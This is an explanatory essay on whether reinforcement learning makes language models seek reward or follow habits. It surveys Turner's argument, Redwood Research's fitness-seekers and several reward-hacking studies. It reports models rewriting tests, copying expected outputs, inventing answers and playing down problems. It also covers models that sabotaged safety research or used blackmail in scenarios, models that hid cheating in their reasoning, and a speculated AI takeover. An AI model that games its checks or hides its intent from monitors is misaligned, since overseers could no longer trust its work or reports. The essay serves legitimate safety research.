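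Suppose the answer key wrongly gives 17 × 24 as 418, and the model has seen the key. A model that pursues right answers writes 408, and one that pursues reward writes 418. A model that follows habits writes 408 if its habit is to multiply and 418 if its habit is to copy the key. Because habit can produce either answer, a single observation rarely shows whether a model is following a habit or pursuing an aim. The coding agents that searched sealed repositories for deleted fixes may have been following a habit of searching, or they may have been trying to find a fix that would pass. A real model could also combine these tendencies.

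Ordinary training also does little to distinguish a model that pursues right answers from one that aims only to pass the checker. Suppose the checker is right on 990 of 1,000 training questions. Both models earn the same reward on those 990, so only the other ten can favour one over the other. With a perfect checker, they would earn the same reward on every question. A worse checker favours the model that aims to pass, but it also favours one that has only learned a trick that gets wrong answers passed.

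The old argument assumes that the model has an aim, but it matters little whether that aim is right answers or reward, because extra computing power helps with both. A model that only follows habits has no general reason to seek more computing power.

### Reward as a chisel

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alexander Turner argues that reinforcement learning usually won't produce a system that aims at reward. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose reward over completing the task when it could have only one.

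Turner's argument starts with the reward's role in the algorithm, which is to strengthen whatever led to it. He compares reward to a chisel that carves habits of thought into the agent. In the correct attempts at 17 × 24, the model multiplied, so training strengthened multiplying. Training could have strengthened a thought about reward only if the model had such a thought during a successful attempt.

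He imagines a robot whose trainer rewards it by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot may later learn what the button does. But training has taught it to find trash and pick it up, and pressing the button doesn't put any trash away. The robot even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of cleaning.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce models that want reward, just as evolution selected for spreading genes but didn't produce creatures whose main aim is to spread them. Selection for reward also favours pursuing anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then seeking red objects works as well as seeking reward. Similarly, the right answer always accompanies reward on a mathematics problem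 with a sound checker.

Theorems also guarantee that, under certain conditions, some learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward. Turner objects that those conditions don't hold in the real world. If they did, he writes, a person's learning process could force them to travel across the world to take cocaine, simply because it would be extremely rewarding.

Turner's argument shows that training on reward doesn't by definition produce a reward-seeking model, but it doesn't show that such a model is unlikely. In 2023 he limited the essay to policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO. Even with these methods, a simple update rule can produce a complicated network, which might learn to work out what will earn reward and then do it.

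Turner also makes an exception for very long training. In an online discussion, somebody asked him about taking powerful systems that use long chains of reasoning and training them on the outcomes of varied tasks until they learn to pursue outcomes in general. He agreed that this could be a very bad idea, because training for agency may well produce agency with a broad scope, but he didn't think it would obviously lead to disaster. Developers have moved towards such training since they began rewarding agents for finishing long tasks.

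### What Turner changed his mind about

Turner withdraws one of his arguments in a later defence of the essay, published under his online name, TurnTrout. He had reasoned that a system hasn't yet learned about reward early in training, so training can't strengthen thoughts about reward until the system has other motives. But a language model is trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Some of that text describes clever AI systems as chasing reward, and the model may behave that way because it classifies itself as a clever AI system. Turner therefore considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022.

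He still expects that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. He would consider himself wrong if a published experiment found a model that preferred reward to completing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. The model would also have to try to influence the reward signal, without instructions or examples that taught it to maximise reward.

On this definition, most checker gaming isn't reward-seeking. A model that stores a test's expected outputs passes in an unintended way, but it doesn't touch the process that assigns the reward. Turner cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* as evidence that reward itself does little to motivate models. In that experiment, Anthropic gradually led Claude towards editing its own reward function, and Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence about tampering, which is only one way to pursue reward. Turner acknowledges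 that nobody knows how to test reliably for the others, because different motives can lead to the same action.

TurnTrout's distinction also matters less for the old argument than for his dispute with other researchers. In a comment on a study of reward hacking, he accepts that a model may be optimising for something like passing the tests. Seeking computing power or information about the scorer could help such a model for much the same reasons it could help a model optimising for the reward itself.

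### Models that aim to do well in training

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) objects that reward-seeking is too narrow a category. A *fitness-seeker* is a model that aims to perform well in training and evaluation. One kind is a reward-seeker, which wants high reward on the current episode. Another might want training to reinforce each of its actions, and a third might want developers to deploy it, whatever its reward.

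Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) gives a reason to expect models to aim at scoring well: this aim is simple, works across every training task, and doesn't require a model to work out why scoring well would serve some further purpose. Redwood Research predicts which aims training favours by tracing how each one would affect a model's chances of being selected. A model that edited a log file because it wanted a high number there would not improve its chances if training used a separate copy of the reward. Very different aims can also lead to high scores. For example, a model that wanted paperclips in the distant future would do well in training if it understood that good scores would give it influence later.

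A sceptic can reply that a model aiming to score well must still learn how to prove a theorem or repair a program. Once it has those skills, the aim may add little extra reward, in which case training would not particularly favour it. This argument is weaker where the checkers have many different flaws, because a general aim of passing would then help the model find new exploits.

Redwood sees signs of fitness-seeking in current models, which store the answers to tests and play down problems in their work. But it calls this behaviour somewhat incoherent and its own analysis speculative. It also says models may do careless work on hard-to-check tasks simply because they had too little feedback to learn to do them well.

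Fitness-seekers would be less dangerous than a model with a long-term plan for the whole world. A reward-seeker pursues reward in the present episode, and would report another copy's misconduct if that earned it reward. If the episode allows only a few actions, the model has little chance to seize anything. These limits resemble the reset and the deadline that Armstrong proposed for an oracle. Developers could also satisfy many fitness-seekers with few resources, by giving them the high scores they seek as long as they seem to behave. The agents that ruined their own tasks to help others in the Hugging Face attack don't fit this selfish pattern well.

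Redwood nevertheless expects that a fitness-seeker far more capable than people would eventually find that taking control was the most reliable way to secure even a modest reward. The same reasoning led the classical oracle to try to raise its confidence from 99% to 99.9%. In the near term, Redwood worries more about safety research that looks sound where someone might check it and is poor elsewhere. It also warns that one copy might acquire a more ambitious goal while working and pass it to others through shared memory, and that outsiders could manipulate a fitness-seeker by offering it what it seeks.

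### A trick learned from 190 examples

Researchers have tested how far gaming spreads beyond the task where a model learned it, because a narrow habit should stay on that task, while a model that pursues passing results should find new tricks on new tasks.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives models the Countdown number puzzle in two files, one with the problem and one with the test. The model can write an expression that reaches the target, or it can cheat by changing the problem or rewriting the test. Training rewards anything that passes the test and adds a small reward for format. A separate calculation, which training never uses, shows whether the model solved the original puzzle.

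Only two of eight models learned to cheat when the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly. The researchers then trained the resistant models to imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before applying reinforcement learning again. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including roughly 190 cheats (about 1.2%). After this training, the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of problems. When the researchers removed the cheats from the solutions and repeated the training, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the problems.

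Both runs used the same reward, so whether the model learned to cheat depended on a few examples. This fits Turner's account, in which reward strengthens what a model already does. The way the models cheated also fits. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, a trick that o4-mini had used in its examples. A smaller Qwen model that had learned to cheat without examples always changed the target number instead. Either trick earns the reward, so pursuing reward alone wouldn't explain why each model stuck so closely to one.

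The cheating did spread, however, to HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The share of apparently successful solutions that cheated rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. These models couldn't rewrite the tests as they had in the puzzle, but they copied expected outputs from the tests they could see. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit a checker.

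That is plausible, since the trick had changed. Penalising cheating during training on the puzzle also reduced it on HumanEval, from 38% to as little as 15%, which links the two behaviours. But a disposition to take shortcuts may still be a broad habit. The rates also depend on a language model's judgements of which solutions cheat, and these agreed only moderately to substantially with people's. The effect varied between models too, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated on the puzzle, even after imitating the same examples.

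Reward hacking spread similarly unevenly in other experiments. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained models on some exploits for coding problems and then tested them on new ones. After this training, Qwen models used the new exploits more often only when asked to hack, while OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models did so whether asked or not. The Qwen models seem to have become better able to hack without gaining much inclination to do it.

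*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) used four small games with different loopholes. Models learned to act safely only when a situation looked like a test, to copy text that raised an automatic score, to change an exposed score field, and to overstate how often they were right. Some strategies transferred to other settings to a limited extent, and other models could learn them by imitation. In several cases, the strategies were harder to remove when learned through reinforcement learning. Changing a score field comes close to the tampering Turner has in mind, but the training rewarded it directly, so a habit would also explain it.

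### Before and after reinforcement learning

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) builds eight settings to look for gaming in finished models. In each, a model can score well by doing something its users don't want. In one setting, the model must complete several written tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty, and a program checks only that every answer is there and in the right format. A model games this setting if it invents an answer without mentioning that the file is empty. In another, an email assistant can tell its user to ignore a message that recommends replacing the assistant.

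The researchers compared four pairs of open models, such as DeepSeek's V3 and R1, in which the second model is the first after further training on checked answers. The second model gamed more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code therefore seems to affect behaviour in email and customer service too, though less strongly.

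The rise may partly reflect greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a complicated setting to cheat. Some of the later models had also trained with learned reward models on a wider range of tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues can't tell whether training rewarded similar exploits or gave the models a general way of reasoning that leads to them.

In one setting, much like the example of the wrong answer key, the model gets a multiple-choice question and is told the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer. This was one of the three settings where models gamed most, which counts against the idea that they simply want right answers. However, a model may take the remark about the grader as a hint about what the user wants.

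Varying the amount of reasoning gives mixed evidence. All six models with adjustable effort gamed more at high effort than at low effort, though the difference was within the margin of error for three of them. This increase is consistent with models working out how to pass. But the two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning as at any other setting, which looks more like a habit.

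An explicit instruction not to use the exploit nearly eliminated gaming in a setting about sales quotas but had less effect on coding problems. A model pursuing only a pass would have no reason to obey unless it expected the checker to enforce the instruction. The sales result therefore suggests that many models also aim to follow instructions, or at least do so out of habit.

### From cheating on tests to sabotage

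Anthropic reported a much wider spread in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues. They used reinforcement learning to train Claude models on exploitable coding environments from Anthropic's own training. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat in these environments went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*, the models still cheated but didn't become broadly misaligned.

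Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and a prompt that hinted at two ways to cheat: ending the program before the tests ran, or storing the expected outputs. After 24 steps of GRPO, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. The researchers then measured misalignment with a set of conversations and two written scenarios. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. In the other, it could frame a colleague so that its company would expand the AI's trading programme.

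Models that had learned to cheat scored higher for misalignment than models that hadn't, unless they were trained with an inoculation prompt. This prompt told them that passing the tests was their only goal and that hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. Inoculated models still cheated, but scored about the same as models that never learned to. Training seems to have strengthened the models' understanding of what they were doing along with the cheating itself. A model may learn that it is the sort of system that acts against its designers' wishes, but only if it cheats without permission. If reward for cheating simply produced a desire for reward, the inoculation prompt should have increased misalignment.

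None of the three readings predicts blackmail very well. A model with narrow habits wouldn't try it, and blackmail doesn't help a model that wants to get a coding problem right or pass the current test. The result looks more like a change of character. For the old argument, this means training on a faulty checker might lead a model to seek influence even when influence wouldn't improve its score.

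*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that models can learn to cheat through reinforcement learning alone without becoming severely misaligned. The paper notes that the Anthropic study also trained its models on synthetic documents, which may have contributed to its stronger effect. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the Anthropic work with open models at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, and Jose and Stastny note that this replication found no measurable benefit from inoculation. The misalignment scores in *Shallow Beliefs* come from written scenarios and a Claude judge, so they are weaker evidence than misconduct with real consequences.

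### Can a model's reasoning reveal its aims?

A model's chain of thought can show how it came to cheat without showing what it was pursuing. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 faced the missing file in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' test, it read the checking program, saw that only the format mattered, and invented a summary of an article it had never seen. Its chain of thought doesn't show whether it was pursuing the score or trying to finish the user's task in the only way it could find.

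Even when a model explicitly mentions reward, its motive is ambiguous. Turner lists four explanations for a sentence such as "To get higher reward, I should do X". The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating what it has read about AI systems, treating reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward for its own sake. Turner counts the model as a reward optimizer only in the last case.

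Yu and colleagues cut models' written reasoning short and found that it may also have little effect on the answer. When the reasoning had little effect at the start of training, that effect rarely grew much later. On tasks such as rearranging a grid of numbers, accuracy could rise while the written steps shrank to a vague plan. Training on a small set of good worked examples before reinforcement learning made the reasoning more complete and increased its effect on the answer.

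These small models could often solve the puzzles without writing anything down. An agent that spends days on a problem probably relies much more on its notes, so METR's reading of the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack deserves more weight than a short explanation of a puzzle answer. But notes that guide an agent's actions may still leave out why it is pursuing the result.

A model's stated beliefs can also be a poor guide to how training will change it. Jose and Stastny trained some models on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a helpful way for developers to find weaknesses. The models then spoke well of cheating and held to this view when challenged. Yet after they learned to cheat, they scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models trained without the documents. The documents had raised misalignment in the blackmail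 scenario even before reinforcement learning, but the difference remained when the researchers left that scenario out. The same idea had protected models when it appeared in the training prompt.

Training can also make the written reasoning less revealing. Khalifa and colleagues describe earlier work by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which a model first cheated openly in its reasoning, then learned under stronger training pressure to hide its intentions while still cheating. Cutting the reasoning short is a partial check that doesn't depend on the reasoning mentioning the cheating. If a model can pass the checker after writing only a small part of its reasoning on a problem that should take many steps, it has probably used a shortcut. Researchers have used this method to detect hidden cheating in mathematics and code, but it can't distinguish a model that copied the answer out of habit from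 one that pursued the reward.
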